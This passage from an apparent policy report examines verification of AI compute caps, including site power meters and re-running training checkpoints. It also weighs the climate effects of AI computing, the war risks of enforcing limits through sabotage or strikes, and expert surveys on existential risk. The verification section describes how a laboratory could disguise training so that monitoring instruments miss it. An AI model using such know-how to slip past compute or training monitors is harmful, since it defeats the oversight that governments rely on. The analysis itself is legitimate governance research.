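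Re-running samples works here too. The developers would save the network's parameters at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for each, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. Repeating 1 per cent of the training would take sixteen H100s about two days for FourCastNet 3, and one H200 less than three hours for U-Cast. This takes much less time than profiling, which would add 12 to 53 per cent to the total training time if inspectors used it for 1 per cent of the run.

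A site-wide power meter is less useful when some training is legal. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also pick up permitted training and could not show which run produced the signal or how large that run was. A weather centre could train its networks on a separate machine, but small centres might not be able to afford one.

Physics simulations may also become harder to tell apart from AI as climate models include more neural networks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge.

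### A classified weapons computer

A nuclear laboratory cannot let a foreign inspector read its code or repeat a warhead simulation. Even a detailed record of electric current could be sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure of neural networks from physical signals, and such signals might also reveal something about a weapons code.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar secrets by measuring very little. Under the 2010 New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' shape. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, inspectors could test that claim by checking for neutrons, which did not reveal how the object worked.

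A power meter for the whole site could play a similar role. It would show whether the machine's power use had the rhythm of training but reveal little about any simulation it was running. The laboratory would have to do any permitted AI training elsewhere, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. But the lack of a training rhythm is weaker evidence than a lack of neutrons, because a laboratory could disguise its training. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, 13 per cent of the best-disguised runs went undetected for a day, although the disguise nearly doubled the computing that a small test model needed.

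For closer checks, the United States, Russia and the IAEA spent 1996 to 2002 developing "information barriers", instruments that would measure a sealed container and show only a green or red light. Governments never used them. The host had to trust that the instrument was not recording secrets, and the inspector that it was not rigged to show green.

Another approach compares a warhead with a reference warhead, but somebody first has to prove that the reference is genuine. Kimpson points out that recordings of permitted computing have the same problem. The problem is especially hard to solve at a weapons laboratory, because inspectors could not read the code to confirm that the reference recording showed a weapons simulation.

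Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. The laboratory's computer would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The laboratory would later send the encrypted file to the centre, where software would check that it matched the commitment, run an agreed test and report only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets. This seems realistic for a company's AI model, but a weapons laboratory would have to send its most secret code to a site that its rival had helped to build.

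The laboratory might prefer to let inspectors examine its hardware. Inspectors could count the chips, confirm that the chips were poorly suited to training, and read the power meter. Baker and colleagues suggest copying an IAEA practice in which inspectors read instruments on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner may check a random sample of the instruments for hidden functions. Hardware inspection would slow the laboratory's computing somewhat if it had to buy less suitable chips, and would require years of work if it had to rewrite its codes.

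The IAEA's experience is a better guide for climate centres than for weapons laboratories. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes. It does not inspect the weapons laboratories of the recognised nuclear powers.

Countries verifying arms-control treaties have also had more time to catch violations. American officials in the 1980s wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, though they did not expect to detect every violation. Building enough extra missiles to matter took months or years. El Capitan could reach MIRI's training ceiling in less than a day, so occasional visits would not be enough and the instruments would have to run continuously.

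## Projections of how AI computing changes greenhouse gas emissions

Data centres cause about 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel, and AI accounts for part of that, so limiting AI computing could cut emissions only slightly. Limits could also raise emissions if they blocked AI tools that help factories, buildings and power grids waste less energy. The main estimates of the emissions those tools could prevent are several times larger than the emissions of all data centres, but they depend on generous assumptions about how widely people will use the tools.

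### Electricity use and emissions to 2035

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the most widely used projections. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That would be around 3 per cent of world demand. AI-focused centres, which hold large numbers of specialised chips such as the H100, would use about 465 TWh of it, more than three times as much as in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, shows consumption by conventional centres rising by 40 per cent. From these figures one can work out AI's share in 2025:

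conventional centres: (950 − 465) ÷ 1.4 ≈ 346 TWh

AI-focused centres: 485 − 346 ≈ 139 TWh, or 29 per cent

By 2030 the share would be about half.

The agency's *AI and climate change* puts the emissions from data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, out of 35 billion from all fuel burning. They would reach 1 per cent of the total in 2030 in its central projection, or 1.4 per cent if AI spread faster and chip and power shortages eased. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because power grids are getting cleaner. In the central projection they rise by almost 80 per cent by 2030, which makes AI's part roughly:

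180 million tonnes × 1.8 ÷ 950 TWh ≈ 0.34 kg per kilowatt-hour

465 TWh × 0.34 kg per kilowatt-hour ≈ 160 million tonnes

Closing every AI-focused data centre in 2030 would cut world emissions by less than half a per cent. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres together would emit around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035. IEA (2025) gives 500 million tonnes as a high case.

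These figures leave out back-up generators and the manufacture of chips and buildings. They may also understate the effect of new demand, which can keep old coal plants from closing. But even if coal supplied all of AI's electricity in 2030, emitting about 1 kg per kilowatt-hour, the total would be 465 million tonnes, or 1.3 per cent of today's emissions.

### The IEA's estimate of savings

In the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case, existing AI applications spread through industry, transport and buildings and cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times what data centres emit in the agency's central projection. The case excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring.

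The estimate combines savings from particular uses. Better control of heating and air conditioning can save around 10 per cent of a building's energy, and better routes and driving save 5 to 10 per cent of a vehicle's. Adjusting the fuel mix in a cement works can improve its efficiency by more than 2 per cent. Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the agency's 2025 report, also reports fuel savings of 10 to 20 per cent for self-driving trucks.

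The total saving depends on how many people adopt these measures. If a third of buildings had controls that cut their energy use by 10 per cent, the energy use of all buildings would fall by only about 3 per cent. The IEA warns that nothing now under way would ensure wide adoption, and that the total saving could be marginal without it. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many buildings and machines also lack the sensors and connections that the software needs.

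Even the full saving would be modest. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that existing AI tools could cut energy-related emissions by around 5 per cent in 2035. The agency calls this cut "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

Efficiency can also encourage consumption, which economists call a rebound effect. Self-driving cars, for example, might burn less fuel per kilometre but tempt passengers away from trains. The IEA discusses such effects separately and does not subtract them from the 1.4 billion tonnes. According to its 2026 figures, well-documented uses of AI could save 3 per cent of the energy that final users consume in 2035, but faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent. The two percentages are measured against slightly different totals, but growth could plausibly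 cancel the whole saving.

### How Stern and colleagues reach several billion tonnes

In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Stern, Romani and colleagues at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. The estimate covers three sectors that together produce nearly half of world emissions.

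| Sector | Emissions in 2023, billion tonnes | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Annual saving, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20 per cent more electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Substitutes take 18–33 per cent of the market instead of 8–14 per cent | 0.9–1.6 |
| Meat and dairy, "highly ambitious" version | 8.7 | Substitutes take 27–50 per cent | 1.7–3.0 |
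| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | More sharing of vehicles, and cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

For food and electric cars, Stern and colleagues start from the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, with slow early sales, then a rapid rise, then a plateau. They rate each product from −2 to 2 on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, and each of the 125 combinations of ratings corresponds to a market share. The researchers then judge how AI would change the ratings by 2035 and read off the new share. For instance, AI might improve the taste of a meat substitute by finding proteins with a better texture. On the steep part of the curve, a small change in rating can add a lot of sales, so the result is sensitive to the researchers' judgement.

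More than half of the top estimate comes from meat and dairy. To reach that estimate, substitutes would have to cost no more than real meat and dairy in every product category and win up to half the market by 2035. Without meat and dairy, the total is about 2.4 billion tonnes.

The power estimate also looks high. Better forecasts can't make the wind blow harder. They mostly help by letting grid operators use electricity that would otherwise go to waste when supply exceeds demand. For output to rise by 20 per cent in this way, the grid would have to be wasting:

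1 − 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 17 per cent

The loss is a few per cent in most large markets today, but it may grow as countries build more solar and wind. Better maintenance and storage could also add some output.

Stern and colleagues' baseline assumes that governments keep their announced climate pledges, and they count AI's savings in addition to those cuts. They leave out rebound effects and any use of AI that raises emissions, such as finding oil. On the other hand, they also leave out savings in heavy industry and other sectors, and they assume that data centres will emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes by 2035, mostly well above the IEA's range. They don't publish their underlying data.

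### How much of the benefit anyone has demonstrated

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight sources, including IEA chapters, the study by Stern and colleagues, and documents from Google and Microsoft. Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic papers, and 36 per cent cited nothing. The rest relied mostly on company publications.

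Some estimates of AI's savings are poorly supported. The IEA report repeats an estimate that AI tools could avoid up to half of the material waste in construction, which Joshi traced to the website of a cost-estimating firm that gave no evidence. Google has often claimed that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. Joshi traced that figure to a blog post by a consultancy, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google also compared the emissions of its solar mapping tool with the 6 million tonnes avoided by rooftop panels the tool had helped to plan. That figure includes all the emissions the panels avoided, although many of their owners would presumably have installed them without the tool.

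Joshi also classed 150 of the 154 claims as being about "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition. The other four, all from one 2023 Microsoft document, involved general chatbots or coding assistants, and he found no case in which such a system had led to substantial, verifiable emissions cuts. Yet he cites scenarios by the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI, which produces text and images, uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the non-profit Climate Change AI, likewise says that the AI that helps the climate is mostly different from the AI that uses the energy.

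The review has limits. Joshi wrote it for environmental campaign groups, and it counts claims rather than tonnes of emissions saved, so a large saving counts the same as a trivial one. Joshi did not test the models behind the billion-tonne estimates. He also describes the result of Stern and colleagues as a 36 per cent cut in global emissions, but they estimated that AI would close 36 per cent of the gap between current pledges and a more ambitious path. His sources date from 2023 to 2025, so they offer little evidence about newer systems that can carry out long technical tasks.

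The supporters have a stake in the question too. Google and Microsoft contributed to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), and its reviewers included employees of Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Joshi does accept that some applications have produced measured reductions. Many small savings are probably real, but nobody seems to have shown that they add up to billions of tonnes.

### What a cap on training would change

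Most of the claimed savings need only small models. Training a network with 10 million parameters to control heating, using 10 billion sensor readings, would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, and one H100 could do it in about half an hour. Wind and sunshine forecasts for power grids depend on weather models, which also take less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

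Better meat substitutes might need protein models. AlphaFold 2 took less than a tenth of the permitted compute, and a group that wanted more could keep using the largest existing models. But developers of self-driving vehicles might need training runs above the cap. MIRI's earlier draft suggested an exemption for these vehicles. Stern and colleagues project savings of about 0.4 billion tonnes from shared vehicles, and much of that could come from car-pooling apps with a human driver. So even without an exemption, a cap would directly threaten at most about an eighth of the savings in their lower estimate.

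Both main estimates also assume AI roughly like that of 2025. Neither accounts for the possibility that a far more capable system would solve climate change, and a cap on computing power would delay or prevent such a system. But some of the outcomes that Stern and colleagues assume, such as meat substitutes that cost the same as meat, may need better AI than they acknowledge.

A cap on training would not save much electricity. If training took 10 per cent of AI computing, as Amazon's figures for its own cloud suggest, ending all of it in 2030 would save about 47 TWh and 16 million tonnes of emissions. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the chips' owners would more likely use them to run existing models for more customers than leave them idle. Customers have uses for that extra computing. The IEA finds that tasks such as making videos, or running software agents that work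 through many steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

A cap would cut emissions more if it reduced demand for chips. Companies order many chips because they expect models to improve, and they might order fewer if they no longer expected this. Developers might also focus on small, specialised models, which use less energy per answer. But people tend to use models more when answers are cheaper, so the net effect is hard to predict.

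### What a limit on chips would change

A limit on the total number of chips would affect electricity use much more reliably. The IEA bases its projection on shipments of servers, and expects annual shipments of AI chips to more than double between 2025 and 2030. If a limit held AI-focused centres at their 2025 consumption, the saving in 2030 would be:

(465 − 139) TWh × 0.34 kg per kilowatt-hour ≈ 110 million tonnes

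The limit would avoid emissions equal to about 0.3 per cent of the world total, or 8 per cent of the 1.4 billion tonnes that the IEA thinks existing AI applications could save in 2035. If that estimate is right, a limit that blocked more than about a twelfth of the savings would raise emissions overall. If the real savings are a tenth as large, the limit would have to block most of them before it raised emissions.

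The useful applications would probably fit under such a limit. In Schneider Electric's scenarios, traditional AI uses about 7 to 14 per cent of AI's electricity in 2030, while holding consumption at the 2025 level would allow 30 per cent of the projected total. But a limit would also raise the price of chips, and a company selling chatbots could outbid a cement works or a grid operator for them. Governments could prevent this by reserving some capacity for energy uses. Many control systems also run on ordinary processors inside a building or vehicle, which a limit on data-centre chips need not affect.

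A slower build-out would have mixed effects on the energy industry. It would free transformers and gas turbines for other buyers, who now wait years for them. But some renewable and nuclear projects would lose their main customer, because technology companies signed around 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025 and have agreed to buy electricity from dozens of planned small nuclear reactors.

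The chip limit would have little effect on global temperature, whether through the emissions it avoids or the AI-driven emissions cuts it could prevent. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45°C. Avoiding 110 million tonnes a year for ten years would therefore prevent about 0.0005°C of warming. Losing all the emissions cuts in the IEA's scenario for a decade would add about 0.006°C, and losing those in Stern and colleagues' top estimate would add about 0.02°C.

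## Arguments that enforcing a limit could raise the risk of war

A limit on computing power would have very little effect on the climate, but it could greatly change the risk of war because somebody would have to stop a country that ignored it. The evidence on this is thin, consisting of a draft treaty, a few past attacks on weapons programmes, some game-theory models and a role-playing game.

### What the draft treaty lets states attack

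Article XII of MIRI's draft authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, and military action to destroy hardware. A member could take these actions against another member, a country that never joined, or one that had left.

The draft puts conditions on such attacks. The attacker needs credible evidence, and except in an emergency it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. In return, other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as a provocation.

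That promise would not bind a country outside the agreement. Russia, for example, would not be on the Executive Council at first, and if it never joined the treaty, the treaty would not stop it from answering a strike with its nuclear forces. The conditions also do little to restrain the most powerful members. A single country can attack on its own judgement. The Council reviews each attack, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself.

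Scher and colleagues state the right to attack explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They also cite precedents. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, and they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

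Governments have sometimes used force to stop a dangerous technology, as in the attacks on Iraq and Iran. None of these attacks led to a nuclear war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Security Council responded with sanctions, which didn't stop its programme. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, so the attacks on Iraq and Iran are a poor guide to what would follow a strike on a data centre in either country.

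A strike on a data centre could also destroy scientific computing there, such as climate modelling. The draft would gather chips into declared sites. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, suggests that countries might build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, as insurance in case cooperation broke down. The draft asks attackers to spare civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

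The more chips remain, the sooner governments would have to consider force against a country that abandoned the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might be able to build a superintelligence soon afterward if it had working chips. If the world had dismantled its chips and factories, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would leave plenty of time for diplomacy. Keeping the chips, as the draft agreement does, protects climate models and medical research but would give governments less time to decide whether to attack.

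### Mistaken accusations of cheating

A government might attack because of a false alarm. Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same about China. Even good instruments would produce many false accusations if cheating were rare. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, that ten of them are cheating, and that the instruments catch 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest sites:

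10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct accusations

990 × 0.01 = 9.9 false accusations

With these invented numbers, more than half of the accusations would be false, which shows why an alarm should lead to an inspection rather than a punishment.

Under the draft, an accused country has to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council can order a "challenge inspection", and the country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling rather than attack first. But a challenge inspection requires consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil. Its rival would then have no peaceful way to resolve its suspicion.

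The low ceiling on training would give countries more time to investigate a suspected violation. A country caught slightly above the ceiling would probably be far from building superintelligence, so others would not need to bomb it immediately. A higher ceiling would leave more room for large biological models but less time to investigate.

Better algorithms could use up that time. Carlsmith points out that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with 1 per cent of a paused leader's compute would catch up in:

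log2(100) × 8 months ≈ 53 months

Carlsmith thinks progress would slow during a pause, since researchers need compute for experiments. But inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a small research group, so suspicion could persist even after they had counted every chip. He compares this with the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for years in a huge secret programme because the treaty had no effective way to verify compliance.

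### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies more on threats than on a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because militaries want some of the capabilities it would forbid. They expect governments to deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

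The sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

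Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* summarises the argument that the first country with superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage even over rivals with nuclear weapons, giving them good reason to attack before it succeeded. Wildeford is sceptical that mutual sabotage would keep the peace, and so are most of the published replies.

One problem is that deterrence needs a line that everyone can recognise. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher write that the line must be clear and possible to monitor, and that the state making the threat must be able and willing to act. They add that AI projects would have to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals while remaining vulnerable enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that rivals can detect dangerous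 progress early enough for an attack to prevent superintelligence. Barnett and Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, so these criticisms come from people who favour a different plan.

Better defences could make the threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage secretly, governments could deter one another only by threatening missile attacks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Carlsmith has a similar worry and calls the arrangement "dangerously unstable", though he thinks it might play some part because it could emerge without a treaty. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that the threats invite miscalculation because they never settle into an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its policy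 alone.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the model predicts that the two countries will sabotage each other. The incentives become less stable when the model adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. The model therefore supports the part of the argument for MAIM that predicts governments would resort to sabotage, but it gives no reason to expect that sabotage would prevent a war between them.

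In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They say states would threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could at least make those threats predictable. This argument relies on a forecast of how governments would behave. If the forecast is right, it also strengthens the case for MIRI's treaty, because the alternative to Article XII would be attacks without agreed conditions or inspections.

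### Power over the chips

Whoever decided which large computers may run would have power over every industry and army that depends on them. Opponents of severe controls argue that a government could use this power to make itself permanent. That would be an existential catastrophe even without a war, and some opponents think it could be worse than extinction because it might bring enormous suffering with no prospect of escape. They consider the danger greatest when democracy is already weakening in many countries.

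Monitoring chips may intrude on users more than monitoring uranium, to which supporters of controls often compare them. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly to make bombs and generate electricity, and inspectors can watch the reactor without watching the millions of people who use its electricity. A chip can do almost any kind of computing, so inspectors may need to know what its users are doing. Opponents of controls say nobody has found a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy and freedom.

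The best answer is that uncontrolled AI could also concentrate power. A company or government that built the first superintelligence might dominate everyone else. Carlsmith points out that a slower pace would give countries more time to protect their checks and balances. He also suggests ways to limit abuse, such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and setting an expiry date for their powers. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over each other, which would make it hard for either to take over the system alone. But it has no expiry date, and it gives other countries much less protection against the two acting together.

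The objection about privacy is also weaker for some controls than for others. MIRI's draft would normally leave phones, laptops and small clusters unmonitored, and a power meter on a large site reveals little about its users. Limits on research are more intrusive, since the draft suggests interviewing former AI researchers and monitoring where they work and live. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research around the world would be much scarier than the controls on chips. The argument against draconian control is therefore strong when applied to a worldwide search for forbidden ideas, but fairly weak when applied to a register of large data centres. There is little historical evidence for judging the argument, because no institution has ever controlled the world's computing.

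Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulation. The agency that certifies American aircraft doesn't build any, and an AI regulator wouldn't need to own AI systems either. No neutral body exists to play this role between rival countries. If an international agency had to approve a new American model, its Chinese staff might pass the design to their government, and its American staff might do the same with a Chinese model. Countries might avoid this by putting all development into one joint project, or one country might become strong enough to impose the rules on the rest. Carlsmith worries most about the second outcome. A rival that saw it coming might go to war to prevent it.

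Carlsmith gives other ways in which restraint could do more harm than good. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries, and the world would be exposed to nuclear war and pandemics for longer. To account for this longer exposure, he assumes that causes other than AI pose an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year. In a simple model, each year of delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. If enforcement made war more likely, the required reduction would be larger. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a well-run pause to meet this requirement easily, and he supports building the capacity to slow down. He is less confident about pauses that last for decades.

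### War caused by a race

These dangers would not justify abandoning a limit if unrestricted competition were more likely to cause a war. Scher and colleagues think it is, because AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and encourage first strikes. They argue that a halt would reduce both this danger and the risk of losing control of AI.

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could undermine this ability, for instance by helping a country to find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The enemy might then attack while its weapons could still survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the incentive as a formula for the smallest gain that would tempt a country to strike first:

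V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the loss from making the attempt itself. If D is 100, I is 1 and the chance of success is 10 per cent, the gain from success would have to be 910 for a strike to be worthwhile, about nine times the damage from failure. With a 90 per cent chance, a gain of about 12 would be enough. AI that made an arsenal easier to find would raise π, so a first strike would become tempting for much smaller gains.

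In the same model, a race to build AGI is more dangerous than a nuclear standoff. A country that waits in a standoff survives because it can retaliate, but one that waits in the race may end up powerless against the winner. If the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers too. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the winner gains complete dominance. If AI gave its owner only a modest lead, both sides would have less reason to strike first.

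Smaller advances in AI could also start a war by accident. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the views that military AI could change how governments see the balance of power and that autonomous weapons could escalate a clash faster than people could stop it. In another model of the race, RAND includes conflict between great powers among the risks of speeding up AGI. These are plausible causes of war, but the arguments don't establish how likely each one is.

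The nearest thing to an experiment is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which people play governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The people who run the game have also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it and make the world less stable. The game therefore provides some support for fears about both a race and restrictions, but the evidence is weak because the players risk nothing and the designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, which may have influenced the results.

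Whether a limit would need much force to hold it together depends on how governments see the danger. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Suppose that a surviving world led by the country itself is worth 1 to its government, and a world in which neither side dominates is worth m. If the rival is going slowly, the country should do the same when:

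0.9 × m > 0.5, or m > 0.56

A government that accepted these odds would keep the agreement voluntarily as long as it valued a world shared with its rival more than 56 per cent as much as one it led. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so each side would need good evidence about the other. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model, where each side cheats whatever the other does. But a government that didn't believe in the danger would race whatever its rival did. Scher and colleagues defend military action mainly as a way to deter such a government.

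Some strategists would avoid both a strict limit and threats of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against its rivals' new weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Cold War governments took a similar approach when they made their nuclear forces able to survive an attack. Scientists could keep their chips under this strategy, and a country that could withstand a surprise would have less reason to strike first. But this resilience wouldn't stop a developer from building a system that nobody could control.

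## What expert surveys say about the size of each risk

Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, so the usual estimates of existential risk come from asking people. Their answers about AI can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Answers also depend on which outcome the question asks about. One group of forecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of mass death but below AI as a cause of human extinction.

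### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is still the most careful attempt to compare several risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran it from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions about world events. The rest were experts on particular risks, mostly from universities, laboratories and think tanks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made their own forecasts, debated them within their own group and then in mixed groups, and forecast again.

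The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years, but not on questions about 2100. For those, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what other forecasters would say, and they gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether these incentives were bad, since they may have encouraged people to guess the conventional view, which could be wrong.

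The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

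### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known individual estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His estimates for specific risks were 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord warned that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They also allow for the likelihood that people will respond to the dangers.

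Astral Codex Ten points out that Ord's total is about 16 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Part of the gap arises because Ord counted every existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and his estimate covers the century to about 2120. In a 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new set of figures.

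### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

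For the main question in the 2024 survey, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question set no deadline. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question produced a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent in the 2023 survey. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

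Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general question, even though the general question includes that possibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey, therefore reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of such outcomes, depending on the question. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give even odds that all occupations could be automated until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found a gap of more than 69 years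 between the answers to similar questions in the previous survey.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods look less robust than they are. The results also depend on who answers. At a public Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent before the discussion, probably because worried people were more likely to attend. The AI Impacts sample is much broader, but it probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can think that AI has a 10 per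 cent chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about something else, though this is a little surprising.

### Panels from 2024 to 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. These estimates sound far more alarming than the tournament's, partly because they cover smaller disasters. The study's examples of a catastrophe include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so the estimates are of little use for judging the risk of extinction.

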